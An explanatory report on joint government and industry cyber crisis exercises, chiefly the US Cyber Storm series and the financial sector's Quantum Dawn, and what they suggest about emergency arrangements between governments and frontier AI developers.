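# Joint government and industry crisis exercises, and what they show about emergency arrangements for frontier AI

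## What a joint crisis exercise is and what it can test

In a joint crisis exercise, government bodies and private companies rehearse an emergency in their real roles. The organisers write a fictional crisis, reveal it to the participants in stages and watch what they do. Governments and companies have rehearsed cyberattacks, financial disruption and power failures this way, and since 2024 they have also rehearsed emergencies involving AI. They mostly want to know whether plans that look sound on paper would work.

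One such exercise, Cy-Phy 23, took place in Canada over three days in October 2023. Its official record is Public Safety Canada's *Cyber-Physical Capstone Exercise After-Action Report*. More than 650 people from about 150 organisations took part, and 32 organisations that run banking, telecommunications, transport and other essential services played the victims of hackers from an invented country. When their main means of communication went down, some players did not know how to reach each other. Reevely (2024) reported in *Major federal cybersecurity exercise found big problems with teamwork, communication, preparedness* that they needed backup copies of the contact details for their backup channels. "You can't have it all in your laptop," said Jennifer Quaid, who runs a Canadian clearing house for information on cyber threats and had a small part in the simulation. The problem is simple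 to fix, but someone reading the organisations' written plans could easily have missed it.

### The parts of an emergency arrangement

An emergency arrangement is anything the parties agree before a crisis about who contacts whom, who decides, what they share and what they do. Any of these four parts can fail while the others work.

The contact list names people who can be reached at any hour, along with their backups, and gives working channels for reaching them. It goes out of date whenever somebody changes jobs. In AFCEA's *Vanguard Shield Cyber Exercise*, Alan Greenberg, the chief information security officer of the city of Atlanta, advised organisations to update their contacts continually and to keep the response plan on paper in case their systems are down. A company also has to know which part of government to call. Another speaker at the same event thought it might be the State Department,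 the FBI or some other agency, depending on the attack.

Decision authority is the legal or agreed power of a named person to order or approve an emergency measure. A company may answer a call at once but take hours to find out who can give approval. Information sharing covers what one side passes to the other, and in what form. The form matters. Reevely reported that players in Cy-Phy 23 shared information badly even within their own teams, partly because they could not understand data from each other's technical systems. The last part is the action itself, such as disconnecting a network or shutting down a service.

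### Kinds of exercise

Much of the American vocabulary for exercises comes from *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a doctrine maintained by FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. The program is still in use. In June 2026, a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), invited public comment on the collection of HSEEP documents. The doctrine divides exercises into those in which people hold discussions and those in which they act. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a scenario, and nobody operates real systems or sends real orders. In a functional exercise, participants work from their own posts and use their real channels and procedures to respond to simulated events, but any movement of staff and equipment is usually simulated too. A full-scale exercise also involves moving staff and equipment in real time,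 often across many organisations.

| | Contact list | Decision authority | Information sharing | The action itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Whether a list exists and who is on it | Whether the parties agree about who decides | What each side thinks it could hand over, and its objections | Whether anybody has a plan for it |
| Functional | Whether the people on the list answer on their real channels | Whether the person with the power uses it under time pressure | Whether usable information arrives, and when | The order, up to the point of carrying it out |
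| Full-scale | The same, across many sites | The same, with several chains of command at work | The same, with more organisations asking at once | Whether staff and equipment can do it |

A tabletop exercise is best at testing decision authority. In an afternoon and at little cost, it can reveal that two officials each believe the other must give the order. It cannot show whether anyone would answer the telephone at 3 a.m., because everybody who would answer it is already at the table. It also doesn't provide strong evidence of what people would do with money and liability at stake. HSEEP tells facilitators to remind participants that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", which helps people speak frankly but removes much of what makes the real decision hard.

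Functional exercises also have a weakness in testing the contact list. Organisers normally brief the players beforehand, and HSEEP recommends checking all communications before the start, so players expect the call and the lines have just been tested. Only an unannounced call at night would show whether the list works without warning. That is closer to what FEMA classes as a drill, a narrow exercise of a single function against a set standard, and it costs very little compared with a three-day simulation.

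An exercise's label does not always show what it tested. ENISA, the EU's network security agency, described its first Europe-wide exercise as a tabletop in *Cyber Europe 2010* (2011), but around 80 players sat in their own offices in 22 countries and had to find one another. They had only the existing directories for the first hour, and then the organisers issued a contact book. Afterwards, about 55% of the member states were not confident that they could quickly find the right organisation in another country in a real crisis, even with the directories. This figure measures confidence, not whether calls were answered, but it is still better evidence about a contact list than a discussion in one room would provide.

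An exercise can't test how companies would respond if none take part. In Cyber Europe 2010, all the players came from public bodies. When a connection between two countries ran into trouble, the agencies of one country decided to leave the problem to its internet provider. That may well have been the right decision, but no provider was playing, so nobody learned whether one would have accepted the task or could have done it. ENISA recommended including the private sector in later exercises.

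### The exercise cycle

Under HSEEP, planners begin by turning a priority set by senior leaders into an objective that an observer can check. In FEMA's example, the staff of a fictional city, Central City, must receive, write and send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification, using the city's notification system. This objective specifies a task, a channel and a time limit. Almost any performance would meet an objective like "improve coordination", which specifies none of these.

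Planners set the objectives first, then write a scenario to serve them. The scenario should be plausible and difficult, with enough technical detail for the players to work on. Its writers normally do not play, since they know what is coming.

The planners then divide the scenario into injects, pieces of information that participants receive at planned moments. A master list gives each inject's time, supposed sender, recipient, message and expected response. Cyber Europe 2010 used more than 320 injects in a seven-hour day. Some went to every player and others only to particular groups, such as law enforcement agencies. One, at about 12:30, announced a meeting of European heads of state. The organisers intended it to make each country's players agree on a public message and write an official report, and ENISA judged that it worked very well.

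Controllers deliver the injects and keep the exercise moving. If the players miss an action that the planners counted on, a controller can send a contingency inject, which gives them another chance to meet the objective. This keeps one overlooked email from stalling an exercise that may have taken two years to plan. But meeting an objective after two extra prompts is a different result from meeting it unaided, and a good report would distinguish them. Controllers also speak for organisations that are not taking part, from what HSEEP calls a simulation cell. If players in a joint exercise call a simulated ministry, they reach a controller assigned to answer, so the call does not test whether they could reach the real ministry.

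Evaluators watch and take notes using a guide that lists the critical tasks and the time allowed for each. They can record what people did and when in a functional or full-scale exercise, but only what people say they would do in a tabletop. When staff are short, FEMA allows one person to be both controller and evaluator.

Debriefing starts as soon as play stops. The players discuss what went well and badly in a session that American practitioners call a hotwash, and the controllers and evaluators hold a separate one. The evaluators then reconstruct events, compare them with what the plans required and look for the cause of each difference. Their findings go into the after-action report, the organisers' written account of what the exercise showed and what should change. Some findings predate the exercise. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), on the ninth edition of the largest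 US government series of cyber exercises, drew partly on what the planners discovered while designing the exercise.

The evaluation team drafts the findings, and the exercise director sends the draft to the participating organisations, whose senior leaders review and confirm the findings. A meeting is then held to seek agreement on the strengths, weaknesses and remedies. The organisations under criticism therefore help decide the wording, which probably makes them more willing to act on the findings but probably also makes the findings milder.

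The cycle ends with corrective actions, each a promised change with an owner and a deadline. FEMA's model example is a seminar to clear up confusion among the organisations that respond to chemical spills in Central City, with dates for planning it and for identifying the people to invite. The city could hold the seminar on time and close the item while its responders remained confused. HSEEP does call for a way to validate completed corrective actions, which in practice often means another exercise. It is harder to tell whether organisations that complete this cycle perform better in a real emergency.

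### Who may read the results

Companies will not describe their weaknesses to a government, or to competitors in the same exercise, unless they have some control over who sees the information next. In cybersecurity the usual tool is the Traffic Light Protocol, which a British government centre for infrastructure security created in 1999. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the current version, in force since August 2022. The sender puts one of four labels on a document or message. According to SecurityWeek, TLP:RED restricts it to the individual recipient. TLP:AMBER lets the recipient share it with people who need to know within their organisation and its clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing with the wider community of people who work on the problem, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The system depends on trust because recipients have to apply these limits themselves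 (FIRST, 2022).

After-action reports are restricted in similar ways. The standard American template, *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), has a space for a protective marking on its first page. Where a public version exists, it tends to contain less detail than the versions participants keep. After Cyber Europe 2010, each member state had its own internal report, while ENISA published a summary that kept the players' views anonymous and referred to countries as X and Y. Public Safety Canada would not name the organisations in Cy-Phy 23 because, it said, the exercise was meant to expose their vulnerabilities. None of the five big banks that Reevely asked would say whether it had taken part. The public report appeared in July 2024, nine months after the exercise and after several delays. Reevely had to file an access to information request to get the briefing note that the department's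 top official had written for the minister.

These are reasonable precautions. A list of companies that cannot reach their own backup staff would be useful to an attacker, and companies that expected to be named on it would not take part. But the precautions also make it harder to learn from the public record. If a published report doesn't mention unanswered calls, the calls may have gone through, nobody may have tested them, or the failures may appear only in the restricted version.

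### Three questions for every exercise

Exercises differ so much in size and subject that comparing their overall conclusions is not very informative. All of them can still be compared on whether people could be reached, who could make decisions, and how long this took.

The useful evidence on whether the two sides can reach each other is a record of attempts to contact named people, preferably including cases where the main channel failed and the first-choice contact was absent. The exercise also needs to establish whether the government can order a measure or only ask for it, and who at the company can agree to it or refuse. An exercise in which officials and executives "worked closely together" may have left both questions unanswered.

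Time is the hardest of the three to measure in an exercise. It includes the notification time, which runs from an organisation's discovery of an incident to its first notice to the responsible government body, followed by the time to reach a decision and the time to carry it out. All of these depend on when the clock starts, which organisations disagree about. In Cyber Europe 2010, the same scenario reached crisis level at different times in different countries, which ENISA attributed partly to their different definitions of its seriousness. The organisers also control the pace. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator can skip to the next morning, which makes the exercise's durations meaningless. Functional exercises give better figures, but participants still know they are in an exercise.

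### What only the developer can do

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build the most capable general AI models. Most of their customers send requests over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents, and never hold a copy of the model. A government can therefore request some emergency measures, or order them if the law allows, but only the developer can carry them out.

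The narrowest measure a developer can take is to cut off an account, which stops one customer, or a thief using that customer's credentials, without interrupting service for anyone else. The developer can also restrict a model, by blocking a class of requests or limiting access to selected customers, or withdraw it altogether. Withdrawal is by far the most drastic of these measures because it also affects every customer who depends on the model, possibly including the agencies managing the emergency. The developer can also search its logs, which record what users asked and what the model answered or did. Officials would need such a search to learn what an attacker had achieved, whether other accounts had done the same, and which victims to warn.

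Participants could actually cut off an account and search for records without much harm, using a dummy account and planted records. A rehearsal of withdrawal would normally have to stop once the order was given.

The developer cannot search logs it has deleted or promised a customer never to keep. Some customers reach the model through a cloud company, which may hold the account and some of the records, so the contact list needs that company's out-of-hours number too. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical values that make the model work, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and nothing the developer does will affect copies already downloaded.

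## The Cyber Storm exercises, 2006 to 2024

Since 2006, the US government has practiced responding to large cyberattacks with private companies in a series of exercises called Cyber Storm, which Congress requires. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the early exercises. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, runs them now and has also held tabletop exercises on AI incidents. Private companies own much of the infrastructure attacked in the scenarios, so officials depend on them for information and most of the repairs. Officials would depend on a frontier AI developer in much the same way.

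There have been nine rounds of Cyber Storm, usually about two years apart. The after-action reports go back far enough that readers can check whether a problem found in one round was still there several rounds later.

### How a round runs

More than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations took part in Cyber Storm IX over three days in April 2024. They played from their usual workplaces around the world, while CISA managed the exercise from a control cell at its headquarters in Arlington, Virginia. This made it a functional exercise, and the attacks existed only in the messages the players received.

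Preparation takes about a year and a half. Technical experts write a core scenario, and planners from each participating organisation adapt it to their own systems. CISA's *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2020) lists eight ready-made plots that planners could choose from for that round. In one, a company's programmers unknowingly download code containing a time bomb from a decoy website. The planners then write the injects their own colleagues will receive. This keeps the details realistic, since an outsider might not know which system a hospital can't do without, but it also lets each organisation choose how hard its test will be.

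CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022) describes the exercise held in March 2022. Players checked their systems on Monday. Live play ran from 8 a.m. on Tuesday to 4 p.m. on Thursday, while the control cell sent or posted more than 2,650 scripted injects. About 60 people represented the participants in the cell, most of them at US Secret Service headquarters in Washington. The controllers added injects in response to players' actions, ran a simulated news service and social network, and held conference calls twice a day with their counterparts at the participating organisations. The debriefing took place on Friday.

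Some of these arrangements probably make the results look better than they would in a real emergency. Players get a directory of the other players, which they would not be given during a real attack. In 2010 each full participant supplied its own evaluator, so companies were largely observing themselves. In 2020 the participants vetted the public report before its release, and only the people involved received a more detailed version.

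### 2006: an overwhelmed response team

The first exercise took place on 6–10 February 2006, with more than 100 organisations at over 60 locations in five countries. Nextgov's *Cyber Storm finds weaknesses* (2006) put the cost at $3 million and called it a tabletop exercise, while DHS called it full-scale. "Functional" fits better than either, since the players worked from their own sites, mostly on a separate exercise network. In the scenario, a loose coalition of well-funded hackers opposed to globalisation attacked energy, transport, telecommunications and computer companies, broke into medical records and fed false stories to the press.

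Reports of the attacks went to the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), the DHS unit that collected such reports and issued warnings. DHS's *Cyber Storm Exercise Report* (2006) describes the team as "inundated throughout the exercise with emails and information". Some of this volume was intended, as the control cell sent more than 700 injects and the players exchanged thousands of messages. But the team also had no clear account of which agencies and companies to deal with or what to do for them.

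The National Cyber Response Coordination Group, a body of senior officials from federal departments, was supposed to put together the overall picture. It had too few technical specialists to interpret the information it received, so it drew on US-CERT's, which reduced US-CERT's capacity when it needed more. Players received several alerts about the same problem and struggled to agree on a response. Most of them treated the attacks as separate incidents, although they were part of one campaign.

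Companies could have helped with this because they knew first-hand what had broken, but the coordination group's members all came from the government. DHS concluded that cooperation would improve if companies had "robust connectivity" to the group, which implies that they didn't have it. Their information presumably had to reach the group through a federal agency or US-CERT's overflowing inbox.

The contact list also failed where organisations had no existing relationship. Players had trouble working out which organisation to contact and whom to ask for. Normal communications failed for only a few players, so the round provided little evidence about backup channels. DHS also found that sharing classified information "proved to be a challenge" and called for a way to rewrite it for people not allowed to see the original.

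Paul Kurtz, who headed an association of cybersecurity companies, told Nextgov that the findings "affirm what many of us already knew was a problem". That was a fair point, but DHS did turn the findings into a list of 66 corrective activities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later checked the list and reported in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) that DHS had demonstrably completed 42 of them. DHS said it had completed one more but could not prove it. Seven were still only planned, and the other 16 were under way without a completion date.

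Cyber Storm II took place in March 2008, with over 40 companies. GAO found that many of the problems resembled those of the first round, including unclear roles and the handling of classified information. But many participants said the exercise had led them to update their contact lists. GAO's interviews covered only three federal agencies, three industries and one representative of the states, so "many" may not be a large number of people.

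### 2010: a draft plan under test

Cyber Storm III, held from 27 September to 1 October 2010, mainly tested the government's draft National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which was meant to settle who does what in a major cyberattack. According to DHS's *Cyber Storm III Final Report* (2011), about 2,000 players and controllers took part, from 13 states, 12 partner countries and about 60 companies and industry bodies. The fictional attackers corrupted the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and the certificates that computers use to check each other's identity. They also designed their malware so that the usual clean-up procedures left an infected machine unable to connect to any network.

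The draft plan addressed one complaint from 2006 by providing for a Unified Coordination Group in which companies sat alongside officials. Company representatives joined its meetings during the exercise. A new federal centre, the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, gathered reports and circulated summaries. Federal agencies found the centre helpful and quick to pass on information they could use.

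Authority was less clear. Many players didn't know what the other organisations could do or were responsible for, and DHS wrote that they "lacked a common understanding of Federal Government response authorities", including where these overlapped. Even within the coordination group, it was unclear which jobs belonged to senior officials and which to their staff, how often the group should confer, and who should receive its information. DHS had sent the draft to participants outside the drafting group only in the weeks before the exercise, so some of the confusion may have come from people who had barely read it. The result is still useful, because many people will not have read the plan when a real attack begins.

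The report also shows roughly how long one decision took, which is rare in the series. By the end of the first day, a working group at the federal centre had recommended raising the national cyber alert level from "guarded" to "elevated". A DHS assistant secretary did so the next morning, after consulting the coordination group, and raised the level again that afternoon.

The decision had little effect. Many players did not understand why the level had changed or what to do differently, and they often learned of the change from simulated news articles. An official with clear authority had made the decision fairly quickly, but nobody had specified what action should follow.

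The government also had trouble getting information from companies. Computer companies worked out technical fixes among themselves, mainly through industry groups and people they already knew. They shared little of this work with officials because of concerns about security and customers. When players did report to the federal centre, they used different formats and channels, which made the reports hard to combine.

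DHS nevertheless judged the plan "a sound framework" whose procedures and roles needed more work. This seems fair for a first test, but it was unclear whether anybody would finish that work before the next exercise.

### 2016: no signed plan

Cyber Storm IV consisted of 15 smaller tabletop and distributed exercises involving more than 1,250 people, many of them from state governments, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm*, an overview of the early rounds. The fifth round returned to a single large exercise, with live play on 8–10 March 2016 and more than 1,200 participants, including nearly 70 companies and industry bodies. Healthcare and retail companies had a dedicated part for the first time.

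More than five years after the draft was tested, players still "did not have a current signed national-level cyber framework to evaluate", according to DHS's *Cyber Storm V After Action Report* (2016). The Unified Coordination Group met anyway, but some of its members didn't know which national plan was in force and so were unsure whether the group still had any standing.

The group worked well enough for exchanging news, but it did not discuss the technical options that companies had proposed, including some from the telecommunications industry's clearing house. It also did not set out what should happen next, and evaluators saw little discussion of "actions". Few of its existing members came from healthcare or retail, the industries at the centre of the scenario. Companies expected a second body of federal officials, the Cyber Response Group, to make the high-level decisions, but its first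 meeting did not include all its members, and it never sent out any official communication.

The 2016 exercise is therefore the most informative on decision authority. Companies brought concrete proposals to a shared forum, but participants left without knowing who would choose between those proposals. DHS concluded that the group's members need enough authority to make decisions and assign actions.

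Participants also had trouble reaching the right people and sharing information quickly. The healthcare and retail sectors each held conference calls about the attack, but some affected players missed them, and there were problems with invitations and distribution lists. Several organisations held back information until they fully understood what had happened. DHS suggested that a picture that was 60% complete, and marked as incomplete, might have been more useful at that point.

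Unusually for the series, the report includes percentages. Of those who answered a questionnaire, 96% said that taking part would help them prepare for a cyber incident, and 53% credited the federal centre with "some level of effectiveness" in the simulated response. Both figures measure opinion, and the second is not very impressive because even slight effectiveness would count as "some level".

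### 2020 to 2024: the final plan in use

DHS published the final National Cyber Incident Response Plan in December 2016, nine months too late for the fifth exercise to test it. Under the plan and a presidential directive, DHS, and later CISA, would help victims protect and restore their systems, the FBI would lead the investigation of the attackers, and an intelligence centre would support both. A sixth exercise, centred on manufacturing and transport, followed in 2018.

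The pandemic delayed the seventh exercise, Cyber Storm 2020, from May to August. More than 2,000 players and observers from about 210 organisations took part, and the scenario again used weaknesses in the internet's naming, certificate and routing systems. Some federal and company players lost time because they could not tell which body to coordinate with. Senior members of the Unified Coordination Group met once. The exercise ended before they could meet again, and CISA also had to drop a planned briefing call for companies.

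Several companies were handling the incident under legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers from disclosure in court, and had to seek approval during the crisis before sharing anything. Others had settled in advance what they could share, with whom and on whose approval. CISA also found that organisations with one incident manager in charge made decisions more quickly. It didn't publish times, so the size of the advantage is unknown, but both measures are easy to arrange beforehand.

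The March 2022 round went best for the federal side. More than 100 companies and 33 federal departments and agencies faced attackers who used a previously unknown software flaw to spread ransomware through office networks and industrial machinery. CISA reported that the coordination group activated "organically" for the first time in the series, because events in the scenario had become serious enough. Its members then held several conference calls a day. CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of four allied countries wrote a joint advisory during the exercise, also for the first time.

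The plan itself mattered much less to companies. CISA wrote that national plans had "limited impact or influence on private sector response". Many state governments, however, had based their own plans on it. Participants complained that the plan, which predated CISA, did not fully separate the agency's work from the FBI's. The round also tested backup contacts by accident, because real incidents kept some executives away and deputies at some organisations had to make the decisions.

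In the scenario for Cyber Storm IX, held in 2024, a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes gained access to badly configured cloud accounts, mainly in the food and agriculture industry. Some organisations lost their main means of communication and had no backup on record. Many had bought their cloud service through a reseller and had no direct contact at the company that ran it. Staff from the cloud companies were available to help in the simulation cell but received far fewer calls than expected. CISA cautions that some players had not discovered the attack when the exercise ended, and that others may not have needed help.

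The same gap could easily arise between an AI developer and customers who use its models through a cloud company. CISA's report lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as participants, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Players who reported an incident to the government in 2024 received no follow-up, which discouraged them from reporting again. CISA and other agencies scored the seriousness of the attack as "high", while the Cyber Response Group thought it should be "severe". Some important agencies could not spare anyone to help with the scoring. The Cyber Response Group recommended setting up the Unified Coordination Group, but time ran out and its activation was only "notional". Companies therefore never saw what the government would do after forming it.

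When CISA published these findings in September 2024, the 2016 plan was again due to be replaced, and a draft of the new version was about to go out for public comment. CISA says the exercises take place every two years, so a tenth would be due in 2026. Whether one took place in 2025 or 2026 is unconfirmed.

### Classified information

A company can't act on a warning that its staff aren't allowed to read. In the United States, reading classified material normally requires a security clearance, a need to know, and access to a secure room or network. In 2010, DHS reported difficulties with clearances and with access to classified facilities and communications. Players also had trouble with "tear lines", which intelligence agencies can use to divide a report so that the part below the line omits the secret details and can go to people without clearance. Someone still has to write that part,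 and someone else usually has to approve it, while the attack continues.

In 2020 and 2022 the intelligence agencies ran a classified exercise, ICE STORM, alongside Cyber Storm. The 2022 run produced the clearest progress on this problem in the series. Intelligence players issued several tear-line reports, and officials and companies used them in their response, although participants told CISA that declassification was still too slow. Declassification is probably easier in an exercise than in a real crisis, because the secrets are fictional and the official who approves a release isn't putting a real source at risk.

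In 2024, companies and state governments complained that federal officials would not share sensitive information with them, even though many of their staff had been vetted or held clearances. They attributed this to a lack of trust. Participants from all sides, including the intelligence agencies, agreed that officials spent too long debating how to label information, much of which was public or had come from companies. Industry clearing houses said they sometimes received sensitive information from one member and passed it to the government, which then told them not to share it with their other members.

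Exercises since 2006 have exposed problems with sharing restricted information. Exercise planners can't do much about this, because fixing it requires giving somebody the authority to release information quickly, and the rules on that are set outside the exercise. CISA cites a 2023 GAO review of 14 federal and seven non-federal bodies, 13 of which reported that limited sharing of classified or sensitive information made it harder to exchange information about cyber threats.

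### What recurred and what improved

The table sorts the main findings by contacts, authority and speed. It leaves out the fourth round, which had 15 separate exercises, and the sixth round.

| Round | Contacts | Authority | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (2006) | Players could not tell whom to contact without an existing relationship | Companies lacked a link to the federal coordination group | Reports overwhelmed US-CERT |
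| II (2008) | Many participants updated their lists | Role of law enforcement unclear | Rules on classified information held up sharing |
| III (2010) | Companies relied on industry groups and people they knew | Federal powers and overlaps unclear | First rise in the alert level took roughly a night |
| V (2016) | Faulty invitations and distribution lists | No signed plan; coordination group discussed few actions | Organisations waited for complete information |
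| 2020 | Unclear which body to coordinate with | Some companies sought approval to share during the incident | Confusion and remote working caused delays |
| VIII (2022) | Deputies stood in for absent executives | Coordination group formed in response to events; plan had little influence on companies | Declassification still slow |
| IX (2024) | Some had no backup channel or no direct contact at their cloud provider | Coordination group's activation only notional | Legal review slowed reporting; no follow-up to reports |

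The findings are almost entirely qualitative. The speed column has only one rough duration, and none of the six after-action reports gives a notification time or records how often players reached the people they tried to contact.

The federal decisions in the authority column concern alert levels, severity scores, advisories and whether to convene a group. None of the reports describes an official ordering a company to do something, or a company refusing. Cyber Storm therefore provides hardly any evidence about the kind of decision that would matter most if a government wanted a developer to withdraw an AI model.

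Each round arguably led to better arrangements. Companies had no link to the coordination group in 2006 but had representatives in its successor by 2010. The federal centre was new in 2010, and by 2016 players accepted it as the coordinator. In 2022 the controllers sent almost four times as many scripted injects as in 2006, though to more organisations, and CISA reported nothing like US-CERT's earlier collapse under the volume. The agencies also wrote a joint advisory. It is hard to say how much the exercises caused these improvements, because real attacks, new laws and larger budgets also encouraged them. CISA attributes the advisory to cooperation already under way outside the exercise.

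The case against the exercises is that the same weaknesses keep coming back. This is partly for harmless reasons. CISA and DHS deliberately recruit new industries, such as healthcare and retail in 2016, water in 2022, and food and agriculture in 2024. If a dairy association that has never dealt with CISA is unsure whom to call, that doesn't mean the banks have forgotten what they learned. Staff also change jobs, so even companies that have taken part before may send people who are new to the exercise.

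This explanation does not apply to the federal government, which takes part every time. In 2006, DHS called for a broader understanding of when the coordination groups activate and what happens next. Players were confused about the same two points in 2016, and in 2024 companies were still asking what the government would do once the group existed. Problems with classified information also persisted from the first exercise to the ninth. Reorganisation is probably part of the reason. DHS had restructured and renamed one of the two coordination groups from the 2006 exercise by May of that year, four months before it published the findings about them.

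Changes in the scenarios explain little of this either, because the scenarios changed less than one might expect. The 2010, 2016 and 2020 rounds all involved the domain name system and certificates. The 2010 malware disabled machines when players followed their usual procedures, and the 2016 malware did so when players blocked the attackers' addresses, as many did. Retailers and hospitals had little chance to learn from the 2010 round, but DHS also noted a "high action bias" among the people defending federal networks, whose agencies had taken part in it.

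On balance, the favourable reading holds for collecting reports and issuing warnings, but the unfavourable one holds for deciding what to do next. Neither conclusion can be firm without numbers. A finding that "some organisations" had no backup channel could mean 5% of them in one year and 40% in another. CISA could fix this fairly easily by recording one simple measure in every exercise, such as how long a company takes to make its first report to the government after it discovers the attack.

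## Financial sector drills in the United States and Britain

Financial firms rehearse emergencies with the government more often than companies in most other industries do. GAO's *Financial Services Cybersecurity*, a September 2020 audit, reported that FS-ISAC, the industry's clearing house for information on cyber threats, had helped lead 30 simulated cyberattacks in five years. DHS and CISA held three Cyber Storm exercises in roughly the same period.

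One reason is that competitors rely on the same infrastructure. Most US share trades pass through the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which works out what each broker owes and then moves the shares and the cash. If it stopped, even a well-defended bank couldn't settle those trades. Ron O'Hanley, chief executive of the custody bank State Street, said, "You're only as good as your weakest link" (Insurance Journal, *Wall Street Banks Quietly Test Cyber Defenses at Treasury’s Direction*, 2022).

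Finance also has strict deadlines. US share trades normally have to settle by the next business day, so a fault that appears after the market closes can leave firms short of cash or shares the following morning.

Regulators also have standing powers. GAO noted that federal regulators generally examine each insured bank on site every 12 to 18 months. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, finds a serious weakness at a firm, it sends a letter that usually asks for a plan within 30 days. Banks and brokers therefore know their supervisors before a crisis starts and have good reason to respond when contacted.

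### Quantum Dawn, 2011 to 2025

Quantum Dawn is the best-documented American series. It grew out of a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) initiative after the attacks of 11 September 2001. DHS organised the first exercise in November 2011, with the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation as host. According to *Quantum Dawn Cybersecurity Exercises*, published by the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), DHS later asked SIFMA to continue the programme. SIFMA, the main trade association for US brokers, investment banks and asset managers, has held an exercise about every two years since.

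Industry organises Quantum Dawn and government agencies take part, whereas the government organises Cyber Storm. The US Treasury, the SEC and the FBI have regularly joined Quantum Dawn. Industry leadership probably makes it easier for firms to take part, but it also means that their own trade association, with help from consultants, publishes the assessment of their performance.

The early exercises simulated an attack on the stock market. In Quantum Dawn 2, held on 18 July 2013, more than 500 people from over 50 organisations worked through several simulated trading days in six hours. The fictional attackers used stolen administrator accounts to set off automatic selling in certain stocks, then issued fake press releases to make the falling prices look justified. They also released a virus to damage the systems that process trades after they are made. By the end, an industry committee had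 decided to close the markets.

The third exercise, in September 2015, focused on keeping the markets open. More than 650 people took part, and SIFMA allowed them to share information only through real channels, such as telephone, email and FS-ISAC's portal. In one part of the scenario, an insider planted malware that took effect after the end-of-day reports. The data looked correct as it entered overnight settlement, but 80–90% of settlements then failed.

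SIFMA's *Standing together for financial industry cyber resilience* (2015) reported that FS-ISAC and the FBI thought firms had involved them appropriately. It also recommended that firms, agencies and regulators jointly set the thresholds that would trigger contact and action between them. They evidently still lacked these thresholds, which are a basic part of any emergency arrangement.

Quantum Dawn IV, held in November 2017, involved more than 1,000 people over two days. On the first day, technicians from each firm used their usual security tools to defend a practice network against a team of attackers. On the second day, firms responded to a scenario in which malware corrupted payment messages and then stopped payments altogether, while hackers took over a major news outlet and published false stories about the crisis.

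One stated goal of the exercise was to determine the role of regulators and other public bodies, including DHS, the Treasury, the FBI and the White House. Deloitte's *Standing Together for Financial Industry Resilience* (2018) recommended defining those roles, so the exercise had exposed the problem without settling it. The report also asked for clarity about what information the government needed from firms and what protocols applied on its crisis calls. It called for simpler industry playbooks too, although firms had rehearsed one of the main ones two years earlier. The public report gives no examples, so it is hard to tell whether firms contacted the wrong agency during the exercise or only said afterwards that they might have.

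The fifth exercise, in November 2019, was the first global one. Its scenario was a rolling ransomware attack on large banks in the United States, Britain and the Asia-Pacific region. More than 800 representatives of financial firms took part, along with over 50 public bodies and trade associations, from 19 countries. Players stayed at their own offices and used ordinary email and telephones, but firms described their procedures in live polls, and several authorities explained what they would do in the scenario. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* (2019) describes the exercise as "not a pass/fail test".

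The format has since moved further towards discussion:

| Exercise | Participants | Format | Main scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| II (2013) | Over 500 | Six-hour market simulation | Share manipulation and damaged trading systems; markets close |
| III (2015) | Over 650 | One-day simulation using real channels | Attacks on exchanges; overnight settlement fails |
| IV (2017) | Over 1,000 | One day of technical defence, one of crisis response | Payments corrupted, then stopped |
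| V (2019) | Over 800 | Play from own offices, with live polling | Ransomware in three regions |
| VI (2021) | Over 1,000 | Crisis simulation with a survey | Ransomware at a global custody bank |
| VII (2023) | Over 1,000 | Crisis calls and discussions over three days, with polling | A critical supplier goes offline |
| VIII (2025) | About 1,000 | Tabletop, discussions within firms, expert panels and polling | Four overlapping emergencies |

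This shift probably happened because the exercises grew. A realistic market simulation for 1,000 people in 20 countries would be very hard to run, whereas a discussion with polling is fairly easy. But the later exercises provide less evidence about what firms can do.

The contact list shows how slowly a simple corrective action can progress. SIFMA's *QDV After Action Report* (2020) recommended a directory of the firms, regulators and central banks that would respond to a global attack. SIFMA started one. After the 2021 exercise it urged firms to join, and after the 2023 exercise it promised to maintain the directory. In March 2026 it still listed "a global directory and/or emergency notification capability" among its next steps (SIFMA 2026). This isn't necessarily a failure, because a directory always needs upkeep. But none of the public reports gives the number of listed contacts who answered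 when called.

### Losing a supplier, and four emergencies at once

Quantum Dawn VII took place on 14–16 November 2023, with participants from over 170 financial institutions. In the scenario, a fictional supplier called Mammoth went offline for several days. Firms around the world used its cloud-hosted service to trade US government bonds and repos, which are short-term loans backed by such bonds. On the first day, SIFMA opened its crisis command centre and held a call to find out who was affected. Firms then described their plans for coping without Mammoth. On the third day, they discussed the state of Mammoth's data with its chief executive and lawyer, and began reconnecting.

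A frontier AI developer could be in Mammoth's position if many firms depended on one of its models for their work. Those firms would have much the same questions: how long the outage will last, whether another supplier can take over, and when it is safe to resume using the model.

Reconnecting is difficult because each firm has to be satisfied that the supplier is no longer compromised. SIFMA's *Reconnection Framework* (2025) divides the process into five steps: assess, remediate, assure, reconnect and recover. Assurance takes much of the effort, since a hacked supplier may have to convince dozens of business partners that the problem will not recur. The first version appeared in 2020 with the Treasury's endorsement, so the industry had agreed on an outline procedure before it rehearsed reconnecting Mammoth.

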